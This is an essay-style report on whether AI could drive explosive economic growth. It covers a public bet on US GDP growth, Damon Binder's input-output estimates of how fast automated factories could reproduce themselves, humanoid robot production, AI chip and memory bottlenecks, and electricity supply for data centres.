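| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
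| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If he wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, meaning its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Recovering from a slump is therefore not enough to win. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18 percent, but the fast-growth side would still need it to reach 115.

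The participants will use the Bureau of Economic Analysis' official figures and count only humans in the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the Bureau's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the participants' honour.

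The extreme scenario would narrowly meet the bet's condition of 15 percent growth. Korinek and colleagues report logarithmic growth of 15.4 percent, which equals an ordinary increase of about 16.6 percent, or roughly 16 percent per person. If capital were scarce, growth would probably fall short of the condition.

At four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side gains on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent. Its members may believe the chance is much higher. If they win, most Americans will probably be much richer, and an extra $100,000 will be worth less to them than it is now. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) favors Moll's side but regards the disagreement as genuine and important.

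Moll could win the bet even if Amodei is right. Growth of 12 percent a year from 2027 to 2033 would more than double the economy without triggering a payout. Moll would also win if human-level AI arrived in 2032 and firms needed a few years to adopt it. A payout to the fast-growth side would be more informative, since no ordinary technology has ever produced a year of 15 percent growth in the United States. But one such year could still be a level effect, a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

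## Manufacturing and how fast factories and robots could reproduce themselves

Anthropic's extreme scenario needs about $65 trillion of new capital in three and a half years, but its model can't show whether that much could be built in that time. Building new factories takes steel, cement and machines from existing ones, so the answer depends on how quickly industry can reproduce itself.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official US data to calculate how fast factories and robots could reproduce themselves. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He finds that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or every two years if people consumed nearly half of it. Starting from today's economy, the first doubling would take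 four or five years.

### The tables and the Von Neumann growth rate

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The most recent full set covers 2017, and Binder uses it to divide the economy into 398 sectors.

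For each dollar of a sector's annual output, the calculation needs three sets of numbers:

- *A*: the materials and services the sector uses up, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel.
- *B*: the buildings and equipment it must have.
- *D*: the buildings and equipment it must replace each year because they wear out.

If nobody consumes anything and every sector grows at the same rate *g*, then

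*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of all the sectors. Total output equals materials, plus replacements, plus new capital. Only one growth rate satisfies this equation with positive output in every sector. It is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, and it is the fastest rate at which the economy can keep growing with given production methods.

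One example is an economy with two sectors, steel and machines. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 50 cents' worth of steel. Steelworks need $2 of machines for every dollar of steel they make in a year, and machine factories need $1 of machines for every dollar of machines they make in a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| | Output per year | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
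| Steel | $50 | $100 |
| Machines | $100 | $100 |

The machine factories use all the steel. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock of $200, so the economy grows by 40 percent a year.

Now suppose that the technology is the same but three-quarters of the machines make consumer goods instead. The remaining $50 of machines can produce only $25 of new machines a year. Of that, $20 replaces worn-out machines and $5 adds to the stock, so growth is 2.5 percent.

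Binder argues that a lack of workers is roughly why modern economies grow slowly. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They have little reason to build far more factories, because they would have nobody to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, that obstacle would disappear.

### How much each obstacle slows growth

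Binder starts with free labour and adds one obstacle at a time, so each row of the table includes the obstacles in the rows above it. Under emergency use, plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance, while under round-the-clock use they never stop. Binder expects robot factories to fall between the two.

| Years for output to double | Current use of plant | Emergency use | Round-the-clock use |
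|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing priced in | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Worse ores and costlier energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, replacing about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. He also includes the cost of the computers that control it. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing power, output would still double every 1.5 years at emergency use.

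Most full-size humanoid robots cost far more than $30,000 today. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $200,000, falling to $50,000 by 2050. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized model for around $13,500. But the price matters much less than whether the robot can do the work, because even at $200,000, a robot that could do $260,000 of work a year would pay for itself in about nine months.

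**Ores.** The copper ore mined in 1900 contained about 2 percent copper, compared with about 0.5 percent today. When the grade halves, miners must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining roughly that much again. Binder estimates that after this doubling, mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper, and 3.3 times as much once the economy had grown tenfold. Iron matters more because growth on this scale uses so much steel, and iron ores get worse much more slowly. Overall, poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by only about one-fortieth. Most of the slowdown in the table's third row comes from energy.

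These estimates stop at a tenfold expansion, which an economy doubling every 1.2 years would reach in about four years. By then, the ore in copper mines would be approaching 0.1 percent copper. Below roughly that level, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium for most wiring, since it is plentiful and conducts well enough in thicker cables. They would have more trouble replacing dysprosium, a metal used in heat-resistant motor magnets. The limited supply of ore is therefore a weak reason to doubt the first few doublings, but a stronger reason to doubt that such growth could last a decade with unchanged technology.

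**Construction lags.** A half-built factory produces nothing. If new capital takes a time *T* to start work, an economy that would otherwise grow at rate *a* grows at the rate *g* that solves

*g* = *a*e^(−*gT*)

With *a* at 80 percent a year, a six-month delay lowers growth to 59 percent and a two-year delay lowers it to 38 percent. Delays also reduce the gain from raising *a*. With a six-month delay, doubling *a* to 160 percent raises growth only from 59 to 98 percent.

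Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that Chinese builders usually take 10 to 12 months and can finish in 6 to 9. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Building that slowly would lengthen the doubling time in Binder's model by only about 12 percent.

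**Consumption.** Binder estimates how much people would reinvest with a standard economic model, in which

growth = (maximum growth − ρ) / θ

Here ρ measures people's impatience and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Setting ρ to about 0.1 and θ to about 1.5 reproduces the last row of the table. People would then reinvest a little over half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital.

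The assumed saving rate has the largest effect of all the assumptions and is the hardest to check. Binder thinks competition would push saving higher. If two equal countries could both grow at up to 80 percent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Owners who preferred to spend their wealth would push saving lower. Still, doubling every 2.2 years means growth of about 37 percent a year, so growth would still be fast if saving were somewhat lower.

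### What the calculation leaves out

All of these figures assume full automation. They also apply to an economy that makes very different things from today's, with machinery rising from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

The figures measure physical output. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP because such rapid growth would drastically change prices. Machines might become so cheap that they counted for little in GDP, as computers did, but Binder considers physical output a better guide to military power and material abundance.

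The model also treats everything a sector makes as interchangeable, so plentiful output in the rest of the sector would hide a shortage of one specialised part. Binder, commenting as djbinder, accepts that he could have missed a bottleneck in chips for this reason.

The data are probably a smaller problem. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries and excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures were faulty. Doubling times for the others ranged from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany.

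Binder concludes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He is right that ore supplies and building times alone would not keep growth in a fully automated economy near trend. But slow adoption, strict regulation or the way statisticians measure GDP still might. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is.

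### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has too few machine factories to grow at its maximum rate, even if robots could staff them. If the two-sector economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year kept its output of consumer goods constant and put every additional machine into making more steel and machines, its stock of machines would take about seven years to double, and less than three more to double again.

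In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition for the US economy, using 71 sectors. He doesn't let consumption fall below its present level. He uses energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and it is the slowest of the essential sectors to expand. Machinery and metals double within months, but energy takes longer:

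- With half of output saved and an average construction lag of six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.
- With 30 percent saved and a lag of one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

The first case implies average growth of about 17 percent a year until the first doubling, and the second about 11 percent. Growth would start below these averages and rise. So even on Binder's account, growth would not be explosive for the first few years after full automation became possible.

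The amount investors put in at the start has surprisingly little effect on how long output takes to double. In a simpler model, they use part of GDP to build a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they contribute 13 percent of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they contribute only 0.1 percent. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of those buildings and houses are little help in building factories.

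Like GATE, Binder's model has a central planner who makes the best possible investments from the first day. Binder accepts that real investors might take time to redirect their money and that the first automated building projects might be slow.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets firms choose methods that suit cheap robot labour, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Firms could do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs. They could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all that time. Some old methods would become attractive again because a robot economy would be short of machinery. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used less machinery than a modern one, but many more workers.

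The savings on offices and other human needs are fairly well supported. The figures for shorter-lived machines are much less reliable, because Binder took the limits on how much cheaper each type could be made from Claude's engineering estimates, which are not based on test data.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the same process a year earlier in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They too expect fully automated factories using current technology to replicate about once a year, but they divide the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines that can build almost anything cut the doubling time to days or weeks. Binder's first three essays cover only the second stage. The two estimates support each other to some extent, because Binder's is based on detailed industry accounts, but both assume full automation.

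### How fast industry has grown before

China's economy grew by close to 10 percent a year for about three decades after 1978, fast enough to double output about every seven years. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy notes that economists don't usually attribute catch-up growth to a sudden influx of intelligence. A sudden influx of labour is a closer parallel. Chinese factories could hire workers from farms for decades, so new machines rarely stood idle for lack of people. They could also import machinery, whereas a robot economy growing faster than any other would have to make most of its own.

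The United States expanded faster for a short time in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière compare how much production of several goods multiplied each year before and after the sudden rise in demand:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 |

Multiplying by 2.8 each year means doubling every eight months, so industry has matched Binder's rates for single products. But manufacturers did this largely by converting car plants, which reduced car production, and a whole economy has no outside plants to convert. US real GDP grew 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, according to official figures, when the country still had unemployed workers to hire and the government was directing industry.

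Binder's first doubling would therefore require four or five years of roughly wartime growth, followed by faster growth than any large economy has achieved. The historical record doesn't rule this out, because every wartime and catch-up economy eventually ran short of workers. But it does suggest that growth in the early years would be hard to achieve without something like a war effort.

### Robots in 2026

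Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. For the first half of 2026, two research firms counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese firms alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). One of the research firms, Counterpoint Research, later counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). The largest maker, AgiBot, had produced 20,000 in total by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

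Most of these robots don't do the work that Binder's calculation requires. Vedomosti attributes the growth mainly to customer service in places such as shops, amusement parks and public transport. In factories and warehouses, companies are still mostly running trials. Denain and Rivière think the rapid growth of 2022–2025 is a poor guide to the future, because customers bought most humanoids for research or marketing.

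Binder writes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Three months earlier, the AI Frontiers commentary described robots as still struggling with laundry. Both can be true, since a robot may succeed in a demonstration but be too slow or unreliable for a paying customer. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists four requirements for commercially viable humanoids: much lower costs, better dexterity and mobility, longer operation without breakdowns, and enough safety to work near people without fences.

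If robots did become capable, a shortage of specialised parts would limit production before a shortage of material did. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that half the weight of the cars made each year, about 90 million at 1,500 kilograms each, would be enough for about 840 million robots of 80 kilograms. But a humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current production of two types of reducer limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of these reducers went into robots. An average for the whole machinery sector would not show this limit.

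Reducers are easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production of them 10- to 30-fold within a few years. If demand took off at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Building 10 million a year would take the equivalent of about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

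If factories built three million robots a year and each did the work of four people, they would add the equivalent of 12 million workers annually. If two billion people do physical work, that would expand the physical workforce by only 0.6 percent a year, and ten million robots a year would expand it by 2 percent. These figures leave out robotic arms, driverless vehicles and the help robots could give in building more robots. Still, they suggest that the world economy could stay fairly close to trend for several years after capable robots appeared.

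Demand now seems to be the tighter limit. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says she doesn't think anyone has found a use for several thousand humanoids at one site.

### If AI masters cognitive work years before robots catch up

Manufacturing is most likely to keep economic growth near its past trend if AI can do office work many years before robots can do physical work. More machines would still need more people to install, operate and repair them during those years, and Binder's calculation would not apply.

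Binder doubts that the gap would be long. He argues that robots have mainly lacked a competent controller, and that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate one. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater and perform surgery.

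This is a good argument that better AI will make robots much more useful. It is weaker evidence that robots will soon be cheap, durable and safe, because a better controller doesn't stop a gearbox from wearing out. Binder also assumes that AI can do all remote work, including tasks that need fast reactions. AI with human-level cognitive breadth could still be poor at those tasks.

People could fill part of the gap. Binder points out that if only one task in 20 needed a person, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. The possible increase is much smaller if people must still do all the physical work. In Anthropic's model, 38 percent of employees do non-cognitive work. If every office worker moved into this work and became as good at it as those already doing it, the physical workforce would be 2.6 times as large. Over 15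 years, that shift would add about 7 percent a year to physical output, if there were enough equipment. If only a quarter of office workers moved, it would add about 2 percent a year.

AI could also make manual workers more productive by planning their work, spotting mistakes and teaching them new skills. Davidson and Hadshar argue that human workers under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That seems optimistic. Even if every office worker retrained for manual work, each worker would still have to produce almost four times as much. There is also a limit to how fast someone laying bricks or wiring a house can follow instructions.

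Automating office work would still bring the one-time gain in Jones and Tonetti's model, so growth would probably rise above trend while firms adopted AI and then fall back. Growth could stay close to 2 percent throughout only if firms also adopted AI slowly or found little use for the office workers it replaced.

A long wait for capable robots could make the later expansion faster, because companies that expected them would have years to build factories for reducers and machine tools. Binder notes that an economy that had already shifted towards automation and capital goods would need less time for its first doubling.

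## Specialised chips and how many AI workers they could run

AI workers run on chips, whether they write software or control robots, and Binder's calculation could miss a shortage of chips. The AI chips sold in 2026 could do the work of about half a million to more than 5 billion people, depending on how much computing it takes to match one person.

### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. It sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each (Shilov 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

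In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would mean about 85 and 110 machines, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. By October the company expected even this to fall short of demand in both years. It was looking for ways to expand further in 2028, and some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

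Fabrication plants use the machines to make logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel are its only competitors. Logic chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data fast enough to keep them running. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. TSMC then joins the logic and memory chips on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called CoWoS packaging.

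| Step | Suppliers | Output | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | About 65 in 2026 | 30% more in 2027, at least 30% more under study for 2028 |
| Advanced logic | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in 2025 | TSMC's yearly investment to reach about $100 billion in 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About $32 billion worth in 2025 | SK Hynix to double its memory wafer capacity within five years |
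| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | About 600,000 wafers in 2025 | Capacity has nearly doubled each year for three years |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which adjusted them for the time it takes to make a chip. TSMC fabricates the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The investment figure is an analyst's estimate quoted in LaPedus (2026), *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. The memory plan comes from NewMaxx (2026), *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*, and the packaging record comes from TrendForce.

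### Which step limits production

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed about once a year. Packaging held production back in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by raising its monthly packaging capacity almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Memory then became scarce, and by the second half of 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory.

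Logic chips were less of a problem at first. AI used only about 12 percent of advanced wafers in 2025, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. In 2026 the main AI chips all moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, its most advanced in wide use. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years because it must build more cleanroom space before it can install more equipment.

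Memory will probably stay scarce the longest. In March, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years and that supply would fall more than 20 percent short of demand through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026). In July, Yang and Li's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* reported that SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected the shortage to be worst in 2027. In August he said the company expected it to last until the end of 2030, but that nobody knew exactly, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030* (2026).

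These forecasts call for some caution because SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts, and because the memory industry has a history of booms that ended in gluts. Output can also grow quickly throughout a shortage, since a shortage means only that buyers want more than the industry makes.

Memory makers could divert some production from phones and computers to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the high-bandwidth memory needed in 2026. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area for the same storage, so the freed wafers would add only about a quarter to its supply. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that manufacturers have little reason to switch.

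### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the cumulative total will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

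Part of this growth came from taking wafers away from other products, which can't continue once AI uses nearly all the advanced wafers. After that, growth has to come from making more wafers or getting more computing power out of each one. If wafer production and computing power per wafer each rose by 30 percent a year, the total computing power of the new chips made each year would grow about 1.7-fold annually.

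### How many workers a year's chips could run

By early 2026 the total computing power sold had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 10 million was added that year. If annual sales grew 2.5-fold, they would reach about 25 million in 2026. This figure is rough but of the right order of magnitude, since Google's chips alone contributed 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

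The number of workers these chips could replace is

(chips × useful speed of each chip × hours in a year) / (speed needed to match one worker × hours a person works in a year)

An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in real work, so we can assume a useful speed of a quarter of that. A chip can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

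The speed needed to match a worker is much harder to estimate. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the human brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. His estimate predates ChatGPT and is based on the brain rather than any actual AI system.

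The table assumes that renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and that the world has 3.5 billion workers.

| Operations per second to match one worker | Computing cost of an hour's work | Workers matched by 2026 sales | Share of the world's workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $0.05 | 5.5 billion | 160% |
| 10¹⁵ | $5 | 55 million | 1.6% |
| 10¹⁶ | $50 | 5.5 million | 0.16% |
| 10¹⁷ | $500 | 550,000 | 0.016% |

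At the top of the table, one year's chips could do more work than everyone alive, while at the bottom they could replace about as many people as live in a medium-sized city. Chip sales would have to grow 2.5-fold a year for ten years to change the number of AI workers as much as moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other. The table's worker numbers are all upper limits, because companies would use some of the chips for training and research.

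The actual cost of running AI systems would be a better guide than comparisons with the brain, but it can't yet show how many AI workers the chips could run, because current systems do only parts of jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The cost of running one of these models for an hour therefore can't be treated as the cost of an hour of human work.

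The cost column still narrows the range. AI has human-level cognitive breadth only if it is about as cheap as people, and few employers would pay $500 an hour for ordinary office work. If the work AI replaces costs $50 an hour, AI at that stage needs at most 10¹⁶ operations per second at the assumed rent, and the chips sold in 2026 could replace at least 5.5 million people. An extra 5.5 million workers would be useful but too few to change world growth much. A chip shortage could also raise rents, and AI would then have to be more efficient to compete with people.

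### Falling costs and rising demand

According to Epoch AI, the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better software lets the same chips do more work, so the number of AI workers can grow much faster than the number of chips.

Suppose AI first matches people at $50 an hour using the chips sold in 2026, and chip sales and efficiency then rise for four years. The table includes all chips sold from 2026 to 2030.

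| Yearly growth in chip computing power sold | Yearly gain in efficiency | AI workers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 50 million |
| 2.5-fold | None | 350 million |
| 30% | 3-fold | 4 billion |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 29 billion |

If efficiency tripled every year, slow chip growth would produce a larger AI workforce than fast chip growth would without the efficiency gains. That gain is well below the slowest fall in cost that Epoch AI reports. In this example, AI workers would outnumber human workers by 2030 even if the computing power of new chips grew by only 30 percent a year.

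The example is optimistic for two reasons. First, the cost reductions were measured for reaching a particular score on a test, and the cost of an AI system that can do a whole job may be harder to reduce. Second, companies have spent much of the saving on more demanding uses. Demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chiam and colleagues found that rents were rising even for chips almost two generations old.

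But raw speed may understate what newer chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for agents.

### Whether lithography can expand fast enough

The strongest evidence for a chip bottleneck is that manufacturers cannot get enough equipment even with plenty of money. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. In July, ASML's chief executive said that customers had already booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext. At €240 million each, 65 machines cost about €16 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions that companies are investing in AI. If more money could quickly produce more machines, somebody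 would probably have bought them. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production now limits the growth of AI computing because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

But part of the shortage comes from a late start. The AI boom began in late 2022, and TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Demand also exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts, according to CNAS. Companies that expected the demand could have begun building earlier, so the present shortage doesn't show how fast the industry could grow at most. ASML is getting some of its extra capacity by shortening tests and converting cleanroom space from research to production, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Once these measures are exhausted, ASML and its suppliers will need new plants and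 trained staff to expand further.

Binder doubts that chips would limit growth for long, partly because they make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs. That share would be small if AI is fairly efficient. An H100 costs about $25,000, or roughly $50,000 with its share of the server and data centre. If an AI worker runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second, replacing a human worker would take about $23,000 of computing equipment. An American worker now has roughly $650,000 of capital behind them, using the ratio of capital to output in Anthropic's model. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the computing equipment would cost $2.3 million, more than three times the value of all the other capital. Binder accepts that much higher computing needs could slow growth a lot, but he expects costs to fall quickly enough that the slowdown wouldn't last.

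Even if chips make up only a small share of capital, they could still be a bottleneck if they are essential. That depends on how fast their supply can expand and whether anything can replace them.

Older chips could ease a shortage of EUV machines. TSMC makes Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without them. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 provides about a third of the computing power of an H100 and uses 57 percent as much electricity, so matching an H100 would take about three A100s and about 80 percent more electricity. ASML plans to increase production of the machines that older processes use from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027. However, older chips would still need fast memory, and they would add to the demand for electricity.

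### The first doublings of output and the later ones

ASML's planned growth of 30 percent a year would double its shipments every 2.6 years. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, the first doubling takes 4.3 to 6.7 years. Planned chip production could therefore keep pace with the rest of industry during that doubling if AI workers were already efficient enough for the available chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of them. If each AI worker needed 10¹⁷ operations per second, there would be too few of them to start an industrial explosion.

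Later doublings would be harder. An economy that doubled every year or two would need EUV production to grow by 40 to 100 percent a year, or each AI worker to need less and less computing. Efficiency gains can probably cover several doublings, since even a threefold improvement in a year allows more than one. But the gains can't continue forever, and once they slow, the number of chips would have to grow about as fast as the number of AI workers. AI could help by designing better machines and training the people who build them, but ASML would still have to make and test the parts.

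Even slow growth in chip production would be fast by the standards of the whole economy. Restrepo's model implies that once computing power does all the essential work, output grows at least as fast as computing power. If EUV shipments kept rising by 30 percent a year, the number of machines in use would eventually grow at about the same rate, which is the threshold for explosive growth. Memory could impose a lower limit. SK Hynix plans to double its wafer capacity in five years, or about 15 percent growth a year, although better designs and wafers diverted from other products would make the supply of memory for AI grow faster than that.

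The shortage of chips is therefore more likely to delay faster growth than to keep growth near 2 percent indefinitely. If AI with human-level cognitive breadth arrived in the late 2020s and cost almost as much as human workers, there would be enough chips for only a few million AI workers in the first year, and growth could remain close to trend until efficiency improved. If the AI cost a tenth as much, the same chips would run ten times as many workers, and factories, robots or electricity would probably run short before chips did.

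## Electricity supply as a limit on growth

AI chips need electricity, and so would the robots, mines and factories of a faster-growing economy. Data centres use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, so doubling their supply would add little to the total. But if the whole economy grew by 30 percent a year, it could need 14 times as much electricity after ten years.

### Power for data centres

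Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent from about 415 TWh in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

The IEA gives the 2025 figure for data centres as 1.5 percent of world electricity demand, which implies a world total of about 32,000 TWh and a data-centre share of about 1.3 percent for 2024. It expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which is 3 percent of the world total and slightly more than Japan's entire electricity use.

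The projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030 has hardly changed since April 2025, when it was 945 TWh (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). Investment has boomed since then, but shortages of equipment and grid connections have made faster growth before 2030 less likely. Money is not the main obstacle, since five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production (Kauf, *Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026).

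If an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, doing one person's work for a year takes about 4,000 hours on an H100 chip running at a quarter of its rated speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight of these chips uses about 12 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An AI worker would then use about 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $600 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. AI companies could easily outbid most other users of electricity at that price.

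The 465 TWh that data centres are likely to add by 2030 could run about 78 million of these workers, or 8 million if each needed ten times as much computing. Matching all 3.5 billion human workers, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would take 21,000 TWh, about two-thirds of the world's present electricity. Better software and chips would reduce the electricity needed. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But newer uses, such as AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

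### What delays new supply

Before a large data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to check whether existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load when demand peaks. If they can't, companies have to build new lines, power stations and transformers. Much of this construction needs permits, and local residents often object.

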